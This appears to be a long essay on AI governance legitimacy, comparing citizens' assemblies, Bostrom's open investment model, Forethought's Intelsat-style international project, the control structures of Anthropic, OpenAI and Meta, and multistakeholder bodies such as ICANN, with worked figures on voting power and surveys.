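Campaigners now want governments to listen to citizens' assemblies on AI. The UN's first Global Dialogue had no role for randomly chosen members of the public. Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* proposes "docking points" at the next Dialogue and at the 2027 AI summit in Geneva, where officials would hear and respond to the results of public deliberations. Local assemblies would supply much of the evidence, and funders would pay for the organisations that connect these assemblies to global meetings.

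By September 2026, Citizens' Track on AI listed about thirty supporting organisations and was designing a toolkit for communities that want to hold their own assemblies. The 2021 Global Assembly had already let anyone organise a community assembly using the main assembly's learning materials, and about 1,300 people in at least 41 countries took part. These community assemblies reached far more people than the main one, but their participants weren't chosen by lottery, and the organisers admit that they still need a better way to collect the results.

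The word "docking" also comes from the Global Assembly, whose experience in Glasgow suggests that a place on the programme is not enough. A citizens' track would have more effect if governments had to reply in writing to each recommendation by a fixed date and explain any refusal.

Landemore thinks that a slow process might come too late, so she proposes three stages:

1. Developers would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models would turn the answers into a draft "constitution" for AI within months.
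2. People from around the world would discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators, and revise it.
3. Countries and regions would hold their own assemblies, with referendums where possible. A final global assembly, ideally convened by the UN, would then approve, amend or replace the text.

If time ran out, the world would at least have the draft from the first stage. The technology for that stage already exists, as Anthropic showed when it used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 of its users.

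Landemore concedes that the people who answered might not be representative, which would limit the draft's legitimacy. She replies that the people who wrote early democratic constitutions shut out women, and that later generations corrected this without discarding the constitutions. That correction took more than a century in many countries, and one that slow would do little to help the farmer if developers make their main decisions in the next few years.

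Surveying more chatbot users would not make up for leaving out everyone else. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 billion of the world's 6 billion adults use chatbots, and that 40 per cent of users and 60 per cent of everyone else want strict limits on AI. The true figure for all adults is then about 57 per cent. A survey of 100 million randomly chosen users would have almost no sampling error but would report 40 per cent, which is 17 points too low. A fair lottery of only 100 people from among all adults would usually come closer. The first stage could therefore easily make a majority look like a minority, and people might trust the result because so many had answered.

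Landemore also worries about letting companies' models summarise the answers. She cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that some were more secular or more individualist than any society on Earth. People also can't easily trace how such a model turns millions of answers into one text. Landemore suggests having several models debate the draft to create a record of their disagreements. But a few companies would still control all the models, as she admits, and they have a stake in what the constitution forbids. Independent researchers could check the summaries if they had a random sample of the original answers, with names removed.

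Her constitution would not be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but which has gained influence over decades. The comparison suits lasting principles better than a decision about the stronger model, which its developer wants to release now.

### A group that nobody elected

The woman in Lima could reasonably ask why she should accept the decision of 100 strangers. She did not choose them, she cannot dismiss them, and her chance of being one of them was about 1 in 60 million. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that giving such groups power would mean expecting everyone else to defer to them blindly. Deliberation makes this problem worse because members come to resemble the public less as they learn, even if they resembled it when they arrived. If support for a policy shifts by 29 points inside the assembly, many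 people outside it probably still hold the members' original views.

Supporters answer that deliberation is meant to do this, since an ordinary poll could report what people think before they have studied the question. A jury also decides on behalf of people who did not choose it. Ireland's example better answers the demand for a mandate, because its assembly only recommended changing the law on abortion. Parliament then put the change to a referendum, and 66 per cent of voters consented to it. A worldwide referendum would face all the difficulties of a worldwide vote, but a country could hold its own referendum before adopting an assembly's rules.

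A small group is also easier to corrupt than an electorate. If a simple majority of 100 people could approve a model worth billions of dollars, its developer would need to win over only 51 of them. Some hosts in authoritarian countries found it hard even to approach people about a political event, and governments there could easily find out who had joined. Organisers could reduce these risks by using secret ballots, keeping names private until the end and requiring a two-thirds majority. A larger assembly would help too, though it would need many more translators.

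Stefaan Verhulst, who studies data governance, and Claudia Chwalisz, the founder of DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, argue for local assemblies instead. These avoid many of the problems of 2021. Members can meet in person, often share a language, and can discuss systems they know, such as cameras in their streets or chatbots in their children's schools. A global assembly also has to find an institution willing to listen, whereas a local one is usually convened by a city council that can act on its recommendations.

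A local assembly in Lima could keep an unreliable chatbot out of the city's schools, but it couldn't stop an American developer from releasing a model that breaks into Lima's banks. Local bodies therefore seem right for most uses of AI but insufficient for a release that affects everyone. There are also options besides one global body or many local ones. The Living Library lists five designs from a report by Connected by Data, a British campaign group, including a series of linked dialogues around the world and an assembly that would review the results of AI summits and scientific reports. Such an assembly could use the UN panel's findings as evidence, and would not need to choose all its own experts.

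### From advice to power

Meta's forums on AI are at level 1 (advice only) on Ovadya and colleagues' scale, and Collective Constitutional AI is arguably there too. The 2021 Global Assembly doesn't fit even level 1 very well, because nobody with authority had asked for its advice.

A company can move up the scale without changing the assembly, by committing to more before it knows the result. Ovadya and colleagues explain that Anthropic's experiment could have reached level 2 if the company had fixed in advance how it would edit the public's principles and on what grounds it could reject them, and level 3 if it had made a binding promise to adopt the result. In either case, the same 1,000 Americans would have proposed and voted on the same statements.

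A company can also give the public more power over some decisions than others. Ovadya and colleagues imagine a developer whose release decisions are at level 2 while its rules for how models behave are at level 4. The company's promise can last for a limited time, such as two years or until a model passes a particular test. The developer of the stronger model could agree to convene an assembly automatically if the model reached a set level of hacking ability, and to apply the safety threshold the members chose unless its board vetoed it and published the reasons.

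But Ovadya and colleagues warn that giving more power to a flawed process can make things worse by binding everyone to a bad decision. They would first check whether members are representative and well informed, whether the process can resist manipulation, and whether the authority can bind itself to the result. The 2021 assembly would struggle with several of these tests. Members who had to rely on a translator's version of one another's opinions could still give useful advice, or perhaps delay a release while others looked into their concerns. They would at least need to understand one another before making a final decision for 8 billion people.

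## Should influence follow investment?

Unlike the members of these assemblies, shareholders usually have a legal right to vote on who runs the company. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes opening this right to the whole world. One or more companies would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can, under rules set by their host state. People, pension funds, charities and governments everywhere could buy shares.

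Bostrom thinks the world is already fairly close to this model, since anyone with a suitable broker can buy shares in Alphabet or Meta. He would like the world to move closer to it, and above all not to move away from it by nationalising AI. He presents the model without much conviction, as an option to compare with others. He means it mainly for the years before AI far surpasses people.

### Three kinds of share

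In Bostrom's illustration, every share earns part of the profits, but a Class A share carries 1 vote, a Class B 10 and a Class C 1,000. Anyone in the world could buy Class A. Classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that had accepted a framework for responsible AI, and founders might receive some of Class C. Bostrom adds that the United States could offer countries that joined its export controls on chips the right to buy Class C shares. The number of votes the woman in Lima gets might therefore depend on what Peru had agreed with the United States.

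Rival powers such as China could invest too, perhaps up to a limit of 20 per cent of the shares for any one country. But a limit on shares would not by itself limit votes, because some shares can carry more votes than others. Suppose that 1 per cent of the shares are Class C, with 1,000 votes each, and the rest are Class A, with one vote each. The owners of the Class C shares would then hold about 91 per cent of the votes (1,000 of every 1,099). A country that had bought Class A shares up to the limit would have less than 2 per cent.

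More generally, if a fraction *s* of the shares carry *k* votes each and the rest carry one, the owners of the high-vote shares hold *sk*/(*sk* + 1 − *s*) of the votes. They have a majority when *s* exceeds 1/(*k* + 1). With 1,000 votes a share, 0.1 per cent of the shares is enough. Bostrom calls his numbers illustrative and says that both profits and votes should ideally be spread widely.

People in poor countries could afford few shares of any class. Bostrom suggests that governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares for them and use their own democratic procedures to decide how to vote. The farmer would then have a say if some organisation raised the money, chose to represent him and asked for his opinion.

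### The argument from inequality

Bostrom accepts that rich people would have more influence than poor people, but asks, "compared to what?" He is mainly comparing this with a project like the one that built the atomic bomb, in which the US government takes over the work. That would exclude the 95.8 per cent of the world's people who don't live in the United States.

He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. It is calculated from a curve that shows what share of the total belongs to the tenth of people with the smallest holdings, then to the two tenths with the smallest holdings, and so on. If *B* is the area under this curve, the coefficient is 1 − 2*B*. If a fraction *x* of people hold equal stakes and the rest hold nothing, the curve stays at zero until it reaches the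 holders and then rises in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a triangle with base *x* and height 1, so *B* = *x*/2 and the coefficient is 1 − *x*. Americans are 4.2 per cent of humanity, so a project owned equally by all Americans and no one else would have a coefficient of about 0.96.

Bostrom estimates inequality in world share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, slightly above the 0.89 for all wealth. Open investment therefore seems a little less unequal than American ownership. He argues that taxes would widen this difference, because governments in many countries would tax the profits and spend the money on their citizens.

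However, the coefficient doesn't show who the owners are. A project owned equally by the people of India alone would score 0.82, much better than open investment, although it would exclude more than four fifths of humanity. The comparison also covers stakes rather than votes. If a handful of founders held the Class C shares in the earlier example, and the other shares were as concentrated as shares are today, the coefficient for votes would be about 0.99, worse than for American ownership.

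Even with ordinary shares, most small investors would not cast their own votes. Bostrom notes that three fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in the largest US companies, and he compares them to elected representatives. Savers can move their money, but they mostly choose a fund for its costs and returns, so a fund's size is weak evidence of what they think of AI.

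Bostrom concedes that one can imagine more inclusive designs, such as a project run by the United Nations. He doubts that the countries and companies that now have the power would pay for it, or that it could keep up with them. It would also have to protect its secrets while employing staff from nearly 200 countries. These are serious objections to a world body that builds AI. They matter less for one that only oversees AI, which members could join without buying a share.

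### States as shareholders

Governments have shared ownership of an important technology before. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to run a global network of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, explains that members invested in the system and voted in proportion to how much they used it. The United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 per cent. Important decisions required a further 12.5 per cent from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so the United States also needed some European support. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

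Intelsat's satellites covered the world by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The founders had agreed to renegotiate, and from 1973 new rules capped the American share at 40 per cent and added an assembly in which every country had one vote. Intelsat later lost much of its business to rival satellites and fibre-optic cables, and became a private company in 2001.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this design. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. The project would divide its equity as follows:

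| Holder | Equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries that stop training the most capable models themselves | 10% |
| Later investors, including companies and individuals | 23% |

Only countries would have votes, in proportion to their equity. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Deploying a model or setting its goals would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Any four founders could therefore block the release of the stronger model, as could the United States by itself. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and only equity held by countries counted, the United States would have 52/77 of the votes, slightly more than two thirds, so only the founders' veto could stop it from making these decisions alone.

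Countries outside the founding group would get very little. Countries would share half of the 10 per cent equally and the other half by population. If every country qualified, Peru would receive about 0.05 per cent of the equity and India about 0.9 per cent. Only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment would sit on the board. Forethought admits that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks it may be the only feasible way to limit American control.

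The draft treaty promises new terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat's other members gained from a similar promise because the American lead in satellites was shrinking. If the American lead in AI grows instead, as Forethought accepts it might, the United States will have little reason to give up votes later.

### Anthropic's shares at $83

Anthropic's first public share offering, in November 2026, partly tested Bostrom's model. Buyers paid about $93.5 billion for 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026). International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reported that the company had set aside up to 20 per cent of the offering for individuals, compared with the usual 5 to 10 per cent in large US listings. Americans could request shares through six platforms, including Fidelity and Robinhood. But investors had reportedly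 ordered about six times as many shares as were on offer, so many people could expect few or none.

Anthropic also listed brokers for individuals in Switzerland, Britain, Japan, Australia, Canada and nine countries of the European Economic Area, as 杨 reported in *Anthropic公布向全球散户配售的网络* (2026). Together with the United States, these countries have about 11 per cent of the world's people. The reported list includes no country in Latin America or Africa. If the woman in Lima had a broker that dealt in Nasdaq shares, she could buy once trading began, but at the market price.

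The filing that Anthropic made before the sale, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes five classes of share:

| Class | Holders | Votes | Part of the profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% from a single share | No |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
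| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on a few matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board | No |

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the filing's warning that Class A shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. The founders own roughly 10 per cent of the company and could give nearly all of that away without losing their majority of votes. If most of them can't agree, their Class F votes follow those of the Class A holders. The Class F share also lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders largely to run Anthropic until then.

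Large investors did not get votes either. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, paid about $26 billion for Class N shares. Some of them also supply Anthropic with chips or computing power and may influence it that way. Anthropic put another 5 per cent of the company, also in Class N shares, into its own Public Benefit Fund. Bostrom hoped that charities would hold shares on behalf of humanity, and the fund comes close to this, but its shares bring money and no votes. A charity would have needed about $14 billion at the offer price to buy 1 per cent of the company for the poor, and the founders could still have outvoted it.

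Many other companies separate votes from ownership. Lichtenberg cites figures that 41 per cent of US public offerings in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous four and a half decades. Bostrom thinks such classes could be useful in AI, because founders may refuse to sell shares to the public if new investors could then abandon the company's mission. But the more control founders keep in this way, the less say the rest of the world can gain by owning shares.

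### Profit and harm to other people

If ordinary shares carried real power, their owners might use it to demand profit. Bostrom replies that AGI could change shareholders' lives so much that they would care about more than dividends. He adds that a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to pursue a public mission as well as profit, has more freedom to put that mission first. Anthropic is one, and it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. That duty covers the woman in Lima, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce it, and in a listed company as large as Anthropic they need at least $2 million worth of shares.

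Shareholders' concern for their own lives may also restrain them less than Bostrom hopes. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing the stronger model now would add $100 billion to the developer's value and cause $300 billion of damage, spread evenly over the world's people. An investor with 1 per cent of the shares would gain $1 billion and bear about $36 of the damage. If Peru's government owned 0.1 per cent, it would gain $100 million while its people lost about $1.2 billion. The investor therefore has good reason to vote for release and the government to vote against it. This supports Bostrom's suggestion that governments should buy shares, but Peru would have only 0.1 per cent of the votes, even if every share carried one. A private investor would have a strong reason to vote for caution only if he recognised that the model might kill or ruin him too.

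Wei Dai, a computer engineer, raised a different objection in a comment on Bostrom's paper. He had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, because he thought a new AI company would increase the risk of human extinction. He finds it hard to accept a plan that would reward founders and early investors who, in his view, made the world more dangerous. Bostrom answers that society should be reluctant to confiscate money from people who followed the rules of the time. Governments could instead tax enormous gains more heavily, for example by adding 10 percentage points to the rate on gains above $1 trillion. Such a tax would redistribute some of the money without changing who holds the votes.

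### The host state's power

The host state can overrule any shareholder decision. In Bostrom's model, the US government could forbid a release or halt development until the company met safety standards. It used a similar power when it put a hold on Anthropic's Fable 5. It can also cap foreigners' holdings or restrict their votes in companies that matter for national security, so a Peruvian shareholder would keep her vote only as long as the government allowed it.

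Bostrom wants the host state to keep its powers over safety but promise not to nationalise the developer, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares. A later government might break the promise, so he suggests placing some data centres abroad and giving several countries electronic keys to those in the United States. If enough of these countries, such as two thirds, withheld their keys, the computers would stop. The keys would give the countries power over the developer whether or not they owned shares.

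He also argues that American property law is more dependable than a treaty. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would continue to cooperate fully on atomic energy after the Second World War, but Congress cut Britain off in 1946. Shareholders, including foreign ones, can sue for compensation under the US Constitution if the government takes their property. Compensation would protect the money they invested, but it would not restore their influence over the developer.

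Bostrom expects politicians and other powerful people who own shares to oppose any attempt to seize the company. They would have the same reason to oppose a costly safety rule, such as a year's delay while hospitals repaired their software. Selling shares to the people who write or influence the host state's laws could therefore weaken the one government able to stop the release.

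## Can companies and civil-society organisations represent the public?

Some companies have given part of their power to people whose job is to protect the public, because a developer's owners can profit from a risky release. At Anthropic, these people are the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and at OpenAI they are the directors of a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. Meta has an Oversight Board that reviews its decisions about what people may post. Charities, trade unions and businesses also take part in international bodies, for their expertise or because they claim to represent someone.

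### Guardians chosen by insiders

| | Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | Existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic | Existing directors | Existing members, with the approval of trustees whom Meta first appointed |
| Main power | Elects and removes four of Anthropic's seven directors | Appoints and removes all the company's directors, and can halt a release | Overrules Meta on individual posts |
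| Who can remove a member | The other trustees, who vote on seats every year | The other directors | The trustees, for misconduct but not for a ruling |

The woman in Lima has no say in choosing or removing any of these people. They might still protect her, but only if they can prevail when the company resists.

OpenAI's board tried to represent the public in November 2023. It was the board of a charity that then controlled the company, and investors had no votes. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that on November 17 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI that had offered them jobs. Many of them had also expected to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and the dismissal put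 that sale in doubt. Four days after the dismissal, Altman was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

The directors had the legal right to refuse, but they would have been left running a company with hardly any staff. Employees and an investor thus reversed a decision on which neither had a vote. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns, so the dispute doesn't show what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous model. The employees rebelled against a dismissal that nobody had properly explained to them, and they might have supported a board that showed them evidence of danger.

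### The OpenAI Foundation since 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26 per cent of it. An agreement with California's attorney general confirms that the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. It also allows the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee to halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker explains that Altman or a designated substitute normally decides whether a model is safe enough, with advice from an internal group. A model they approve would therefore be released unless the committee intervened.

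Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a review by critics of the company. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who attends the company's board meetings without a vote. The agreement gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who served only the Foundation, and OpenAI appointed Christiano about six weeks before the deadline.

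In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control to an acceptable level. He asked the rest of the world to judge developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify. He published this on the day he joined, which is good evidence of his independence, but he has only one of the board's eleven votes.

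The Foundation also has a great deal of money at stake. At the end of 2025, it held OpenAI shares worth about $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, and it gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If releasing the stronger model raised the share price by 10 per cent, the Foundation's shares would gain about $14 billion, or 340 times its 2025 grants. Even a conscientious director could argue that so much money would do more good than a delay. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the agreement protects the public better than earlier plans, which would have left the charity mainly handing out grants. But she adds that OpenAI has to publish very little about how it governs itself, so outsiders can't easily tell whether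 the committee uses its power.

### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic's trustees hold no equity in the company, so they have less reason to want a higher share price. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists four of them: Stubbs, the former central banker Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, and the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity. All four work at American institutions. The fifth seat fell vacant in August 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the Trust to become an Anthropic executive. There is no sign that he did anything improper, but a trustee who hopes for a job at the company could have a financial interest in pleasing it even without owning shares.

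The Trust has less direct power over a release than OpenAI's safety committee. Anthropic's share filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They advise the company and choose directors. Anthropic's risk policy also requires their approval for some decisions, but the company can rewrite that policy. To stop the stronger model's release against the managers' wishes, the trustees would have to persuade the four directors they elected, or replace them. Two of those directors, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee.

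Replacing directors could be harder than it sounds. *Anthropic上市在即* (Ifeng Tech, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that a board committee can refuse the Trust's choice for one of its four directors, the "designated" director, and put the matter to a vote of employees. The committee can do the same if the Trust removes that director without alleging misconduct. Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Anthropic's president, sits on the nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trustees can therefore be sure of only three of the seven seats. The founders normally control another three through their majority of shareholder votes, and employees could decide the last one. They would do so by formal vote, unlike OpenAI's employees, who got their way in 2023 by threatening to leave.

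The trustees can also lose their majority if they are slow to fill a vacancy. One of their four directors resigned in May 2026, and they had still not replaced him in October. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the company's charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie. If the board's six remaining members had split evenly over a release, Dario Amodei would have decided it.

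It is also unclear who could abolish the Trust. An older critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, complained that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or end it on terms Anthropic had not published. loops found no such power in the charter, but thinks the separate trust agreement probably lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the Trust. That agreement was still secret in October 2026, according to loops and to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). If the founders' 50.1 per cent counts in such a vote, other investors could not dissolve the Trust without them. This would protect the Trust from investors who want quick profits, but the trustees would depend on some of the people they are there to check.

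Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, calls the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trustees have not yet faced a public dispute like the one that tested OpenAI's board in 2023. Anthropic could reduce the risk for outsiders by publishing the trust agreement and letting someone other than the trustees fill one or two of the seats.

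### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has faced far more tests, though on smaller matters. The company, then called Facebook, put $130 million into a trust to fund the board and picked the first four co-chairs, who helped choose the other members. The board began hearing cases in October 2020. By the end of 2021, users had sent it more than a million appeals, and it had decided 20 cases, overruling the company in 14. Meta must obey the board's rulings on particular posts unless doing so would break the law. It must respond to the board's policy recommendations but can reject them.

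The hardest case concerned Donald Trump, whom Facebook suspended indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The board upheld the suspension but ruled that it could not be open-ended, and Facebook then set it at two years. The company had refused to answer seven of the board's 46 questions, including some about whether its design had helped spread Trump's claims. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised Meta for announcing these changes hastily.

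Members of Meta's Oversight Board have been willing to rule against the company that funds them. But Meta decides which matters they may settle, and it kept the most important ones for itself. Reviewing cases one at a time also works best for mistakes that a company can undo, such as wrongly deleting a post. A developer can't recall an AI model after criminals have copied it.

### Sharing out the seats

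In a multistakeholder body, governments, companies, researchers and civil society take part side by side. ICANN is the best-known example. After it gave up direct elections, it divided the 16 votes on its board like this:

| Chosen by | Voting directors |
|---|---|
| A nominating committee drawn from all the main groups except governments | 8 |
| Organisations that allocate internet addresses | 2 |
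| Managers of national domains, such as .pe | 2 |
| Companies and others concerned with general domains, such as .com | 2 |
| Groups of ordinary users | 1 |
| The chief executive, who has a seat automatically | 1 |

Internet users elected five of ICANN's 19 directors in 2000, and user groups now choose one of 16. Governments have no vote on the board, but the board needs a 60 per cent majority to reject advice they all agree on. Since 2016, ICANN's participants have also been able to dismiss the whole board if four of the five main groups support this and no more than one objects. The bodies meant to guard the public interest at Anthropic and OpenAI face no similar checks.

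Organised pressure has sometimes worked at ICANN. In 2019 the nonprofit that controlled the .org domain, which many charities use, agreed to sell the domain's operator to a private equity firm for more than $1.1 billion. Charities protested that the new owner might raise prices or censor them. ICANN blocked the sale in April 2020, two weeks after California's attorney general had urged it to, so the charities' protests were not the only pressure on it. ICANN could block the sale because the operator needed its consent under a contract. A developer needs no contract with an international body to release a model, so an AI version of ICANN would first need some comparable power over developers.

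The UN has given people from outside government half the seats in a working group on data governance. UNCTAD's *Data is the new natural resource. Who decides how it's used?* explains that 27 government representatives and 27 people from academia, business and civil society are trying to agree on principles for the movement of data and on who should help write the rules. If the three sectors had equal numbers, civil society would have nine of the 54 seats, or one sixth. The group's findings will go into a report to the General Assembly, where only governments vote.

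Companies can also join governments in making promises. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Most of the signatories were companies, some of which the promises would restrain, and any developer could avoid the promises by not signing.

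### Who turns up

Open invitations attract a fairly mixed group of respondents when taking part is easy. In 2020 the European Commission asked for comments on its plans to regulate AI and received 1,215 replies. By its count, 33 per cent came from individual citizens, 29 per cent from companies and business associations, 13 per cent from civil society (including trade unions), and 13 per cent from academic institutions. Most of the rest came from public authorities.

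The public had less of a presence when experts were writing the technical standards for the EU's AI Act than when the Commission was asking for opinions. The Act, which became law in 2024, leaves much of the technical detail to these standards, and companies that follow them are presumed to comply with the matching parts of the law. A European committee called JTC 21 writes most of them. In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of the committee. About 55 per cent worked for companies or consultancies, and 9 per cent for civil society. Taking part means years of meetings, and a company with a product to sell can treat that time as a business expense, while a small charity has to find a donor to pay for it.

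Representation is also uneven across regions. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) found 84 sets of ethical principles for AI. More than a third came from the United States and Britain, and no country in Africa or South America had produced its own. The UN's 2026 meeting in Geneva drew a much wider range of countries, but attending a two-day meeting is much easier than keeping an expert on a technical committee for years.

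### Why listen to organisations at all?

Organisations often know things that neither voters nor diplomats do. The campaign that led to the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines included groups that cleared mines and fitted artificial limbs, so they could describe what the weapons did years after a war. Organisations can also work on a subject for longer than most ministers do. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of civil-society groups, has worked on internet policy since 1990. According to APC (2026), its representative told the UN meeting in Geneva that digital cooperation had succeeded when governments, companies, researchers and civil society worked together, and that this history holds lessons for AI.

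People who can't vote freely have a further reason to want organisations involved in oversight. If a government uses AI to watch dissidents, its delegate is unlikely to complain, but a human rights group in exile can. About three quarters of the world's people live in autocracies by V-Dem's count, so this is a large part of the case for including anyone besides governments. But organisers can't easily check whether an exiled group speaks for people at home, because those people may be in danger if they admit to supporting it.

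Critics reply that nobody chose most of these organisations. A charity with three employees can call itself a voice of the global South, and a conference organiser who needs such a voice may invite it without checking whom it represents. Funders have influence as well. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) examined computer science professors at four leading North American universities and found that more than half of those working on AI ethics had received money from large technology companies. This doesn't prove that the money changed their conclusions, but the funding makes them a poor substitute for people with no ties to the industry.

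Companies bring knowledge too, and they use their seats to argue for what suits them. Digital Watch's *Main Session 2* (2025) records a debate at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in which Melinda Claybaugh of Meta said there was no lack of AI governance and asked for more attention to opportunity and innovation. Jhalak Kakkar, who runs a research centre in New Delhi, answered that innovation and regulation should develop together, and that civil society needed real influence on the results. Claybaugh might be right about some of the rules, but Meta would bear the cost of new ones, so her presence on a panel isn't evidence of what its users want.

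### Checking a claim to speak for others

An organisation that claims to represent people should be able to show who those people are, how they chose its leaders, what they decided about the issue, and how they could remove a leader who ignored them. APC meets at least part of this standard. It has 73 member organisations and 44 associates in more than 60 countries, and the members elect its board. A developer doesn't meet the standard, however many users it has. According to its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), Anthropic asked 81,000 users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, but those users can't remove anyone at the company.

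The International Trade Union Confederation, whose member unions represent roughly 190 million workers, shows how an organisation can remove its leader. In November 2022 its congress elected Luca Visentini as general secretary. A few weeks later Belgian police questioned him in a corruption inquiry, and he admitted taking a cash donation of just under €50,000 from a charity at the centre of it, but denied wrongdoing. In March 2023 the confederation's general council, which represents the member unions, dismissed him. Elections had not prevented the leader from taking money from a dubious funder, but the members' representatives could remove him once they knew.

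Some organisations don't need members. A laboratory that reports whether the stronger model can break into a bank's computer systems needs good evidence and no undisclosed funders, and having more members wouldn't make its findings more reliable. A children's charity can't be elected by the infants it serves. Such organisations should give evidence or act as trustees, but they shouldn't claim a mandate they haven't been given.

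Even a real mandate gets weaker as it passes upwards. Suppose the farmer belongs to a local union, which belongs to a national federation, which belongs to a world movement of 200 million farmers. The members of each local union vote on whether to support the stronger model's release, their delegate follows the majority, and the national and world bodies do the same. If the groups at each level are numerous and equal in size, just over (1/2)ᵏ of the members can carry the vote, where *k* is the number of levels. With three levels that is one eighth, so a speaker in Geneva could announce the support of 200 million farmers when only about 25 million had voted for the release. The movement could prevent this by adding up and publishing the members' own votes, which would also show how many members had not been asked.

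## Who do people say should decide?

When researchers ask people directly who should govern AI, they find wide support for almost every kind of oversight if people can support several at once. When people have to choose, their preferences are much weaker and differ between countries.

### Agreeing and choosing

Between November 2024 and January 2025, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries. The respondents belonged to online panels, groups of people who have signed up to take surveys, and roughly matched each country's adults by age, gender and region. They rated five possible regulators separately:

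| "AI systems should be regulated by..." | Agree |
|---|---|
| International law and regulation | 76% |
| Industry, government and existing regulators together | 71% |
| The government or existing regulators | 69% |
| The industry that uses or develops AI | 65% |
| A new, independent AI regulator | 64% |

Since 76 per cent accepted international law and 65 per cent accepted the industry, at least 41 per cent must have accepted both. International law had majority support in every country, including the United States and China.

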